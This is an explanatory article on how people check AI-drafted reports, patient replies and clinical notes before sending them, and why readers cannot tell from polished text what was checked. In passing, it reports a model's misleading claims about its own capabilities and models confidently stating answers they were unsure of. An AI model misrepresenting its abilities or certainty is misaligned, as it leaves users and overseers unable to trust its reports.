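# How senders check AI-generated text and what their readers can trust

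## What does a reader normally learn from the fact that someone sent a text?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use language models to draft emails, client reports, letters to patients, court filings and scientific papers, which they then send under their own names. Estimates of how common this is vary. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that authors used a model for 52% of biomedical papers in 2024, based on full texts, or 31%, based on abstracts. Other studies that looked at word frequencies estimated 12% to 16% for the same year. Some people check every sentence against a source before sending the text, while others read the draft once and perhaps look up a figure or two.

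The *sender* is the person who passes on AI-generated text under their own name or authority, and the *reader* is the person who receives it and has to decide how far to rely on it. The reader often can't check the text. A patient can't test whether two drugs interact, and a client who has paid for a report on a foreign market doesn't have the trade statistics to hand. They believe the claim because a particular person told them. Philosophers use the word *testimony* for telling someone that something is so in a way that invites them to believe it on the teller's word. Relying on testimony is an ordinary and mostly sensible way to learn things. The client could look up every figure, but then there would be little point in paying the analyst. Relying on the analyst is sensible if the client has some reason to think that the analyst knows the subject and took trouble to get it right.

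### What a coherent text used to show

Part of that reason came from the text itself. To write a clear page on German import rules, someone had to find the rules, decide which ones mattered to the client and put them in a sensible order, and could hardly avoid reading the page while writing it. Writers who understood little of the subject tended to reveal it by being vague or contradicting themselves. So even a client who knew nothing about import rules could tell from a clear page that its writer had thought about the matter, knew a fair amount about it and had at least read the text through. *Stop Sloppypasta*, a website that campaigns against pasting raw chatbot output into work chats, describes the same habit of judging an author's understanding by the coherence of the prose.

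The writer Dan Brooks calls this the proof-of-work function of writing. In cryptography, a proof of work is the answer to a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but that anyone can check almost at once. *The Problem With AI-Assisted Writing* makes the same comparison, on the grounds that the effort of writing showed that someone had put intellectual or emotional labour into the words. Brooks gives the example of a friend who tutors high-school students and sends their parents weekly progress updates. One parent replied with a 3,000-word email that had section headings and the son's name in bold at every mention. It almost certainly took minutes to read but only seconds to generate. Brooks thinks the parent wanted the social credit for a substantial reply without caring enough to write one.

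Readers have treated a sender's effort as evidence both of regard for them and of accuracy. Brooks is mainly interested in regard, and the parent's email fails to show it even if every word is true. A client reading a market report may not mind how hard the analyst worked on the prose, but does want to know whether the numbers are right. Effort used to be some evidence of that, though never strong evidence, because diligent people make mistakes and executives put their names to ghostwritten speeches long before chatbots existed.

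A language model removes the effort on which both inferences rested. A reader can treat a coherent page as a sign of care only if careless people seldom produce coherent pages, and now they produce them as easily as anyone else. Mollick (2024), a professor who writes about AI, applied this to letters of recommendation, where "the fact that it is time-consuming is somewhat the point", since the time shows that the professor supports the student. The model's letter is no evidence of the professor's interest, but it is persuasive and better than most of those Mollick receives, so a professor who insists on writing by hand may be hurting the student. *We are going to need proof of work for everything* applies the argument to research reports, which are closer to what a client receives. A long, well-formatted report once implied weeks of attention, but now implies a decent prompt (the request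 the user typed in).

Polished text doesn't mean the sender was careless. An analyst who spent two days comparing a model's draft with the trade statistics and found nothing to correct would send the same page as one who spent ten seconds on it. The reader therefore, as *Stop Sloppypasta* puts it, "has no way to know what the sender checked". Readers also can't rely on the quality of the prose to find weak passages. Human authors usually wrote worse when they were out of their depth, but a model's sentences sound equally assured whether the content is right or wrong.

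When a model wrote the text, the reader still knows that someone with a name and a reputation chose to send it. That person presumably would not have sent it if they had seen that it was nonsense. How much this should reassure the reader depends on which errors the sender would have noticed, and that depends on what kinds of errors models make.

### False statements that read like true ones

A model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, given the request and everything written so far. It learned what is likely from the enormous body of writing its developers trained it on. When a fact appears thousands of times in that writing, the likely continuation is usually true. When a fact is rare, the model can still produce something that fits, such as a percentage or a plausible surname and year. "Sales grew by 11%" and "sales grew by 7%" are equally good English, even if only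 one is true. Researchers call the false statements hallucinations.

Training seems to make this worse in one respect. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, draws on earlier research that traces hallucination to training procedures that encourage models to answer even when uncertain. The same work finds that hallucinations are concentrated in rarely documented subjects. *PhantomBench* points out that specialised terms are common in fields such as medicine and law, where people turn to a model because they lack expertise, so the false statements cluster where the person asking is least able to recognise them. Anthropic reported in July 2026 "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

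Developers have greatly reduced the problem, partly through better training and partly by letting models search the web before they answer. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measured errors on real ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on. About 12.9% of the factual claims from its older model GPT-4o were wrong, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode. By December 2025, according to Aigazine, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 was 0.8%, although 5.8% of that model's responses still contained at least one major error, because each response makes many claims. GPT-5's error rate was 1.1% in this later test, down from 4.5% in the earlier one, so the result can depend as much on the test as on the model.

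The best independent figures for late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which tests models' factual recall without search. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In April 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 17%, on an earlier set of questions.

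The 4% and 11% figures don't measure the share of a model's statements that are false, but we can estimate that share more closely for Gemini 4 Carbon, which also has the highest net score, 54. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combined with the 11%, it implies that the model got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, and answered the rest partially or not at all. Roughly one in fourteen of its full answers was therefore false. The test leaves out questions that have become too easy, and a model with a search tool should do better on most of the questions that remain.

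Models can also be unreliable on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time; the leading model scored 92.4%. New releases don't always improve in every way, either. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 had, so it gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

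OpenAI's much-quoted hallucination score for GPT-6 Astra is best disregarded. At the model's launch in September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) listed a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the previous model. The surrounding text suggests that the benchmark counts the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities and has little to do with facts about the world. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the published figure had dropped to 2% and returned to 4.2% within about a day, and quoted two Stanford researchers who complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than before on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, but warns against reading the results as rates in everyday use.

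So no single error rate applies to ordinary business documents. A fair guess is that about one claim in a hundred is false when a current model with search writes about a well-documented subject, and several in a hundred when the subject is obscure.

The kind of error has changed along with the number. Губайловский reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian article of November 2026, that two Stanford researchers repeated 50 widely cited demonstrations of odd model behaviour on twenty models. Nearly half of the oddities had faded, and the newest models hardly ever cited works that don't exist. But a model can still cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. The Decoder reported a test of late-2025 models on research questions that counted these "content grounding" errors separately from reference errors. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate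 of reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7%, while its rate of content grounding errors fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's rate of content grounding errors with search was 51.6%. Anyone can discover an invented reference by looking for it, but somebody has to open a real source and read it to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

Search also introduces errors. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that in the cases where models erred, they failed to retrieve the right material 38.8% of the time, and another 32.7% of the time they found a page on the right topic whose details did not answer the question. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact saw how such errors can appear to ordinary users when it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes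 gave outdated information as current or stated a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Such answers contain nothing odd that would alert a reader to the error.

### A market brief with twenty claims

Suppose an analyst at a small consultancy asks a language model for a one-page brief on the German market for electric cargo bikes. The brief contains 20 factual claims, including last year's sales, the growth rate, the market shares of the largest makers and the closing date of a subsidy scheme. The analyst reads it once, finds nothing wrong and sends it to a client who is deciding whether to enter the market.

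The analyst's check was a *skim*, a quick read of the whole text without consulting any source. Looking up three of the 20 figures would have been a *spot check*, which compares only a few of a text's claims with a source. *Verification* means establishing that a claim is true, or that its source supports it, by comparing it with evidence outside the text. A spot check verifies only the claims it covers, and a skim, however careful, verifies none. Stopping at a skim is tempting because the model wrote the page in seconds, while tracing all 20 claims to their sources might take an afternoon. This difference between the small effort of generating a claim and the larger effort of verifying it is the *cost asymmetry*.

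Suppose the brief lists market shares for the three largest makers that add up to 130%. That is a *blatant error*, one that a competent checker notices while reading, from what they already know. If the brief also puts growth at 11% when the trade association's figure is 7%, that is a *plausible error*, a false statement that seems true and that people usually find only by comparing it with a source. If the largest maker filed for insolvency last month and the brief doesn't mention it, that is an *omission*, missing information that should be there, and nothing on the page looks wrong. Any of these that is still in the brief when the client opens it is a *residual error*.

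Which label an error gets depends on who is checking. An analyst who has followed cargo bikes for years may remember the 7% and question the 11%, so the error is blatant to that analyst, but a newcomer will read past it. Even the 130% is blatant only to someone who adds up the shares. So when a sender reports having read the text and found no mistakes, the reader may not be able to tell whether the text is correct or the sender didn't know enough to spot the errors.

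A sender's knowledge can also make problems in a text harder for them to notice. Camille Fournier's *Guidelines for Respectful Use of AI* describes how easy it is to ask a model some questions, skim the answers, turn them into a document and send it to others, and Fournier admits to having done it. The sender has context that may never reach the page. An analyst who knows that the client sells only to businesses may not notice that every figure in the brief refers to private buyers, though the client might see this at once.

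People can easily confuse what the analyst is answerable for with what the client has reason to believe. By sending the page under their own name, the analyst may have given it an *endorsement*, which means putting a claim forward as one's own and accepting responsibility for its being true, though people disagree about whether a skim is enough for that. If the analyst is fully answerable for the growth rate, the client has somebody to blame and perhaps to sue, but the figure is still 11% on the page and 7% in the trade association's records. If the analyst had added "I haven't checked these numbers", they might have been less to blame for the 11%, and the client would have had a better idea of how far to trust it.

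## Which errors does a quick read catch, and which does it miss?

Several research teams have tested which errors senders catch by giving people AI drafts that contain errors and checking what they sent or signed. Most participants were doctors. Hospitals adopted AI drafting early, and researchers can check a doctor's letter against the patient's record more easily than they can trace a consultant's market figures. Doctors also know their subject and are accountable for what they sign, so most other senders would probably miss the errors that doctors miss.

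### Four errors in eighteen replies

Many American clinics let patients message their doctors through a secure website, and more than 100 health systems use language models to help answer the messages. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with draft replies, which they could edit or send unchanged. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

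Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One patient had urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The draft about the child offered general remarks on stomach viruses.

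Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the errors. For each error, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it, and seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unchanged. At least four therefore edited the draft and still left the error in. So readers can't infer much from signs of editing about whether the editor found the error.

Nearly as many physicians missed the typo as missed the ketoacidosis, which 15 of them overlooked, though the typo should have been the easiest of the four errors to catch. If at least 13 missed each error and the average miss rate was two-thirds, none of the four can have been much easier than the rest. An error is obvious only if the checker thinks of the relevant knowledge while reading. People who read quickly recognise familiar words partly from the words around them, so they can easily read a medicine's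 name as correct when one letter is wrong. The ketoacidosis was probably hard to catch because the reply was about stomach viruses and set the physicians thinking about those. They would presumably have recognised the signs in an exam question about diabetic emergencies.

The experiment was small and artificial. Nobody's health depended on the replies, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual, though knowing that researchers were watching may have made them more careful. The researchers chose which errors to include, so the results don't measure how often a model makes them. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, and some might have missed the ketoacidosis even without one. Still, the miss rates were so high that a considerably more careful group would also have let many errors through.

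### Invented details and wrong abbreviations

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, October 2026) reports a trial in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to go home with papers that staff had assembled from templates or with papers that a language model had drafted and a clinician had reviewed. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 additions that nothing in the child's chart supported, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

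The two kinds of error were equally common before the review. Afterwards, 4 unsupported additions and 16 wrong expansions remained, so the review changed the mix of errors as well as the number. The counts are small, and several errors in one document may share a cause, but the gap between the 82% of additions caught and the 27% of expansions caught is unlikely to be due to chance.

A plausible explanation is that the clinicians had just seen the child, so they could check a draft that mentioned a rash, for example, against their memory of the visit. Their memory was less useful for abbreviations. In doctors' shorthand, "BS" can stand for breath sounds or bowel sounds. If a doctor noted that a child's breath sounds were normal and the model wrote "bowel sounds normal", the error would look like an ordinary, expected finding. The draft no longer shows the abbreviation, so the clinician can't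 see that the model had to choose between two meanings.

Edits to other AI-drafted notes fit this explanation. Ambient AI tools listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revised names, doses and details of tests. A wrong dose looks as plausible as the right one, but a doctor who prescribed the medicine an hour ago knows the right dose.

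The analyst with the cargo-bike brief has no such memory to check the 11% growth rate against. The clinicians' success with unsupported additions therefore probably overstates how many invented claims an analyst would remove by reading. Their results on abbreviations may be a better guide to cases where a false statement reads well and the checker has no independent knowledge of the fact.

Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the hospital's final records as seriously consequential in any of the 117 cases. But 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out an occasional serious error. If one record in 20 contained one, a sample of 58 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The trial also took place in a single hospital department and did not follow the children's health over the longer term.

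### Information that isn't there

Every claim in a draft prompts the reader to think about it. "Growth was 11%" at least makes the analyst think about growth, but the brief never mentions the insolvency of the largest bike maker, so nothing in the text prompts the analyst to think of it. To notice the gap, the analyst has to compare the brief with their own list of what a brief on this market should contain. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation, similarly explains that clinicians find omissions hard to catch because they have to recognise what is absent, whereas with other errors they correct what is present.

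Omissions are also common in drafts that nobody has reviewed. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures in which about 1.5% of sentences in AI-generated notes were hallucinated, and about 3.5% of sentences in the original transcript counted as omissions. Omissions were less often serious. Reviewers judged that 17% of them could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 44% of the hallucinated sentences.

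*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports errors in unreviewed summaries of 100 emergency visits. GPT-4, now an old model, omitted relevant information from 47% of its summaries and added unsupported information to 42%, while only 10% contained outright inaccuracies. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. The Dutch evaluation *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* gave only 6.8% of AI summaries low marks for completeness, and attributed those marks to omissions rather than fabrications.

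A quick read can miss a question left out of an AI-drafted reply to a patient, because the reply still reads like a complete answer. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real portal messages, which found that AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions. For example, a doctor might want to ask how long a headache has lasted before offering any advice.

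People leave things out too, and clinicians do so more often than AI, according to one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite. An editor can also remove something that the AI draft included. Six emergency physicians at a Korean hospital wrote 300 discharge notes by hand and produced another 300 by editing AI drafts, and judges scored the notes from 1 to 5. According to JUCM, the edited notes scored 4.23 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for the handwritten notes and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians had apparently cut some things that the judges thought belonged in the notes. The loss of completeness was small, and the edited notes were still better than the handwritten ones on every measure the judges used. The physicians took a median of 32 seconds per note with AI help and 69.5 seconds without it.

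Omissions may also affect which drafts doctors choose to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 messages that patients sent to Stanford clinics between October 2024 and January 2025, along with the AI draft and the clinician's reply for each. The clinicians used only 132 of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low adoption in other real-world pilots too.

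Chen and colleagues, who were developing an automatic checker for such drafts, had a language model label the errors in all 1,570. It labeled an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The largest difference was in drafts that didn't answer everything the patient had asked, which were 8 percentage points less common among the used drafts. Drafts that lacked empathy, contained another patient's data or greeted the patient by the wrong name were also less common among them. A clinician who has just read the patient's message can notice all of these errors without looking anything up. Even the omitted answers are noticeable, because the patient's questions show what the reply should contain.

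Some errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. These drafts more often lacked a needed referral to more urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points), departed from a clinical guideline (0.9), left out advice on what to do if things got worse (0.4) or omitted other possible diagnoses (0.3). Chen and colleagues had expected this. They argue that a busy clinician has to go beyond the patient's question to catch such an omission, and run through a checklist that nothing in the exchange prompts.

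The argument is more convincing than the numbers. Among 132 drafts, a difference of one percentage point is only one or two messages. The model's labels were not very accurate either. A physician independently labelled 100 of the messages. The model found 58% of the specific errors the physician marked, and the physician marked only 44% of the errors the model flagged. The model was especially likely to miss errors of clinical reasoning, which the physician found in 54 messages and the model in 36.

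Even the large gap between 0.27 and 0.69 has more than one possible explanation. Clinicians may have recognised and discarded the bad drafts, but simple questions probably also lead to better drafts and to replies that clinicians are happy to leave unedited. The model labelled the drafts before any editing, so some of the 36 errors in the used drafts may never have reached a patient. The missed ketoacidosis in the experiment by Biro and colleagues is better evidence that doctors miss omissions, because the researchers knew what was missing and saw what each doctor sent.

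### How the draft steers its editor

A person writing from scratch has to decide what happened before putting it into words. An editor starts with a sentence and tends to ask whether it is acceptable, which is easier. So a nearly right sentence can pass even though the editor would never have written it. Psychologists call this kind of pull towards a starting point *anchoring*.

An experiment outside medicine found anchoring in people who had the source in front of them. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio description, which is narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen. The beginners wrote some descriptions from scratch and edited two kinds of AI draft. For one kind, the model was simply told to describe the scene. For the other, it also received professional guidelines,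 the film's dialogue and its own descriptions of earlier scenes. The beginners made many useful edits to both kinds, adding missing information, changing the timing and rewriting much of the weaker drafts. But the existing wording could anchor their edits, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies.

The video was playing in the same window as the text, so the beginners didn't have to search for a source. If a draft says a man is "handing over" a letter that he is in fact taking back, an editor may change "handing over" to "passing" and feel that they have corrected the sentence. Do and colleagues note that researchers have seen similar behaviour in people who edit machine translations, who may accept or lightly modify a flawed sentence when they should rewrite it. Trained describers might resist a draft's wording better than the beginners in the audio-description study. But the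 physicians in the portal experiment were not beginners at their own work, and most of them left the reply about stomach viruses largely unchanged.

A draft's choice of topics can also influence what an editor checks. If the cargo-bike brief lists market shares for three makers, a careful analyst will probably check those shares. But checking them will not prompt the analyst to ask whether a fourth maker is growing faster than those three.

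Biro and colleagues proposed several explanations for the errors their physicians missed. The physicians may have relied too much on the tool, assumed that the draft agreed with their own view, been unable to see another diagnosis once the draft had supplied a plausible one, or been tired. The experiment could not separate these explanations. The researchers pointed out that 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, and that people become less watchful as a tool becomes more reliable. According to Medical Economics, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed that the drafts were safe to use.

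If people check reliable tools less closely, better models will make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. The audio-description study gives this some support, since the weaker drafts prompted more deletion and major rewriting. O'Kane and colleagues likewise warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one. But a reader can still be better off with the better model. If a model makes 20 errors and its user catches half of them, 10 reach the reader. If its successor makes 4 errors and the user catches only one, 3 reach the reader. The newer model's text has fewer errors, but its reader has less reason to be reassured by the user's review.

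### Reviews that removed most of the serious errors

Some studies show human review working well. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, ran a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Seventeen physicians each prepared a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote without AI. Specialists who didn't know which group had produced each document scored them from 0 to 10. The unedited AI drafts scored 6.0 for summaries and 5.3 for referrals. The edited drafts scored 7.8 and 8.0, and the documents written without AI scored 6.9 and 6.8.

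The physicians in Kyoto did much more than a quick read. They could consult and copy from the patient's record, and the trial estimated that they spent more than six minutes on each summary and about three and a half on each referral. Referrals took them nearly a minute longer with AI drafts than from scratch, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only one specialist scored each case, and the scores measured a document's overall quality, not the share of errors the physicians had caught. So the trial is good evidence that editing can improve a draft, but we can't tell from it how many plausible errors got through.

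O'Kane and colleagues write that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes that doctors dictated to speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018). *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016. The figures are percentages of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect a patient's care. In the review, a professional transcriptionist first corrected the software's output, and then the doctor read the note and signed it.

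| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41, and the doctors then removed about half of what was left. The transcriptionists had the recording, and where they could not make out a word, they left a marked blank for the doctor to fill in. In the terms used for the cargo-bike brief, they verified the text against its source, and finding errors was their job. The doctor's sign-off is closer to what a sender does with an AI draft, so the better comparison is the fall in the share of notes with clinically significant errors, from 14.7% to 7.8%. Halving serious errors is well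 worth doing, but it is a much weaker result than the one O'Kane and colleagues report.

Some doctors seem to have hardly read their notes before signing them. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained the transcriptionist's blanks, which were very easy to see because they consisted of question marks and a line in the middle of a sentence. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

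The software of 2016 also made errors that language models seldom make. It turned "lamotrigine therapy", treatment with an epilepsy drug, into "layman will try therapy". A transcriptionist hardly needs the recording to notice that error. Other errors produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. The software changed a 17-year-old patient's age to 70 and inserted a "no" into a sentence that reported a bile duct obstruction. A language model's errors mostly resemble this second kind, so a reviewer without the source would probably remove a smaller share of them than the transcriptionists did.

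Missing words made up 35% of the errors in the software's output, 38% after transcriptionists reviewed the notes, and 41% after doctors reviewed them. This is consistent with people finding missing words harder to notice, though the increase was small and did not occur in every type of note.

Even careful comparison with a source misses some errors. Zhou and colleagues had two people mark the errors in each note by comparing it with an exact transcript of the recording. On a sample of 33 notes, each person overlooked about 22% of the errors that the other had found, although most of these were minor changes to ordinary words. Both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed some serious errors. In one case, a doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed" and nobody put it back, so the signed note prescribed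 the opioid every four hours, which looks like an ordinary instruction in a patient's notes.

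## Why does checking a claim cost more than generating it, and who pays?

The transcriptionists who removed 91% of the serious errors from dictated notes could check each note against a recording of everything it should contain. An analyst verifying the brief on electric cargo bikes first has to find sources for its 20 claims.

An analyst who wrote a market brief by hand in 2015 spent several minutes finding a reliable growth rate as part of the writing, because the figure had to come from somewhere. *Adversarial Communication* (Glyph, 2026) similarly argues that people who write software themselves can check it as they go. When a model writes the brief, the growth rate is on the page before anyone has looked it up. Looking it up takes as long as before, but it is now a separate task that the sender can skip.

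### Checking one growth rate

Suppose the analyst decides to check the claim that the market grew by 11%. The first step is to work out exactly what the claim says. Unit sales and revenue can grow at different rates if prices change, and the brief may not specify which one grew by 11%. Then the analyst has to find a source. That takes a minute if the trade association publishes a yearly table, and much longer if it sells its data only to members. The analyst also has to judge the source. A cycling blog may have taken the 11% figure from a press release, and two websites that agree are only one piece of evidence if both copied the same page.

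Comparing the claim with the source is usually quick, but the analyst has to check that both use the same measure. A source that reports 7% growth in unit sales doesn't refute a claim that revenue grew by 11%. Finally, the analyst should ask what is missing, because 7% growth means something different if sales fell by 20% the year before.

The checker has to isolate each claim, find a source for it, judge the source and compare the two, so this work grows with the length of the text. It may grow more slowly than the number of claims, because one association report can be enough to check the sales, the growth rate and the market shares. The work of checking for contradictions can grow faster than the number of claims, since 20 claims make 190 pairs, though most pairs are unrelated. The work of finding omissions depends mainly on how much there is to know about the subject and much less on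 the length of the text, and a shorter brief leaves more out.

Reasoning also makes verification harder because a conclusion can depend on several conditions at once. Suppose the brief concludes that the client should enter the market before the subsidy scheme closes. This is good advice only if the closing date is right, the client's customers qualify, the subsidy affects what they buy and the client can be ready in time. The brief may mention only the date. One false figure in a list of 20 doesn't make the other 19 false, but the advice fails if any of these four conditions does. Confirming three of them therefore doesn't establish that the client should go ahead.

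*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) describes this problem in scientific papers. Reviewers can often use the abstract and their knowledge of the field to form a first opinion of whether a result is new or important. But to judge whether the conclusions follow, they have to find the evidence for each claim, work out unstated assumptions and trace long chains of implicit reasoning.

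A model uses about as much computation to generate a sentence that starts with "therefore" as any other sentence of the same length, although models that reason before they answer use more on hard questions. Ma notes that authors used to have an argument's structure in mind before turning it into prose, whereas an author who leaves the writing to a model may never have worked it out. If so, a checker can spend an hour trying to reconstruct an argument that nobody made.

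### The price of a machine check

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of generating articles with the cost of checking them. Seven language models wrote deliberately false or misleading news-style articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, finance and politics. An AI agent (a model that can carry out several steps by itself), in this case Claude Sonnet 4.6, then fact-checked the articles by searching the web. The costs therefore include no human labour.

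| Model that wrote the article | Cost to write (US cents) | Cost to check (US cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio of 169 mainly reflects how cheap Grok-4.1-Fast is. An article by Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 33 times as much to write as one by Grok, but the cost of checking an article ranged only from about 15 to 22 cents. Web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the checking cost. Huang and colleagues priced them at 2.5 cents each, which works out to four or five searches per article.

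An ordinary draft might be cheaper to check than these articles. A checker can stop at the first good source that confirms a true claim, but has to keep searching for evidence of an invented event until they give up. The agent also had access only to public information, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data. The 18 cents paid for an attempt to verify each article, and some attempts failed.

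Even so, 18 cents would pay for only about 21 seconds of work by someone who earns $30 an hour, so the price can't be what stops the analyst from having an agent check the cargo-bike brief. The analyst's time is the larger expense, because someone has to read the agent's findings and deal with the claims it could not settle. Newsrooms and social media platforms, which may receive thousands of articles, have more reason to worry about the price of each check.

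Better models would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The models were worse at detecting errors when the answer came from a stronger model. These checkers were models, but the doctors who sent the fluent reply about stomach viruses had a similar problem.

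Ma doubts that better AI alone will close the gap between generating claims and checking them. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to examine each of them, and careless people can go on using unreliable models. This argument is convincing for a journal, which can't control how much people submit, but less so for an analyst who sends one brief a week. A more accurate checker that takes less effort to use would make that brief easier to verify.

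### Editing a reply to a patient

Once a checker finds a fault, somebody has to fix it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients need. This Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient portal conversations also found that the drafts often leave out follow-up questions. The researchers used nearly all of the conversations to train models and tested drafts on 700 messages. Clinicians wrote replies to 400 of these specially for the study, without the usual time pressure. For the other 300, the researchers used the replies that clinicians had actually sent.

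A language model then compared each AI draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It counted content found only in the reply as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft as a deletion. By this measure, the best models would save clinicians 25% to 26% of the edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given instructions on the topics a good reply should cover, and its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote. But only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, so most of the editing would have been deletion.

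When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it saved only 24% of the edits, so a saving of a quarter is less disappointing than it sounds. Doctors evidently answer the same message in different ways, and many would presumably send an adequate draft even if they would have written something else. The measure therefore probably overstates how much they would edit, but it also leaves out the time it takes to read the draft. The headline of Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026) may turn out to be right, but the study didn't time any actual editing.

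The missing questions are better evidence that checking can take a lot of work. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Patient Care Online describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking medicine for acid reflux and had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. To notice that this question was missing, a doctor would have to think about the woman's nausea much as if there were no draft, so the draft would save little work besides typing.

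Glyph claims that verification often takes as much effort as doing the work, so using AI saves effort only if somebody else does the checking. This fits the case of the woman with nausea, but it is too strong in general. The emergency physicians in Korea produced better discharge notes when they edited AI drafts than when they wrote their own, and took less than half the time. But they already knew the cases. The analyst has to look up everything about cargo bikes, so would save much less time.

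### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers take a long time to find but almost no time to check. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that they are 83 and 97. Zhou, Xu and colleagues cite factoring and certain optimisation problems as examples. Software that calculates the cheapest mix of ingredients for animal feed, for instance, can output a second set of numbers with its answer, and a short calculation with those numbers proves that no cheaper mix exists.

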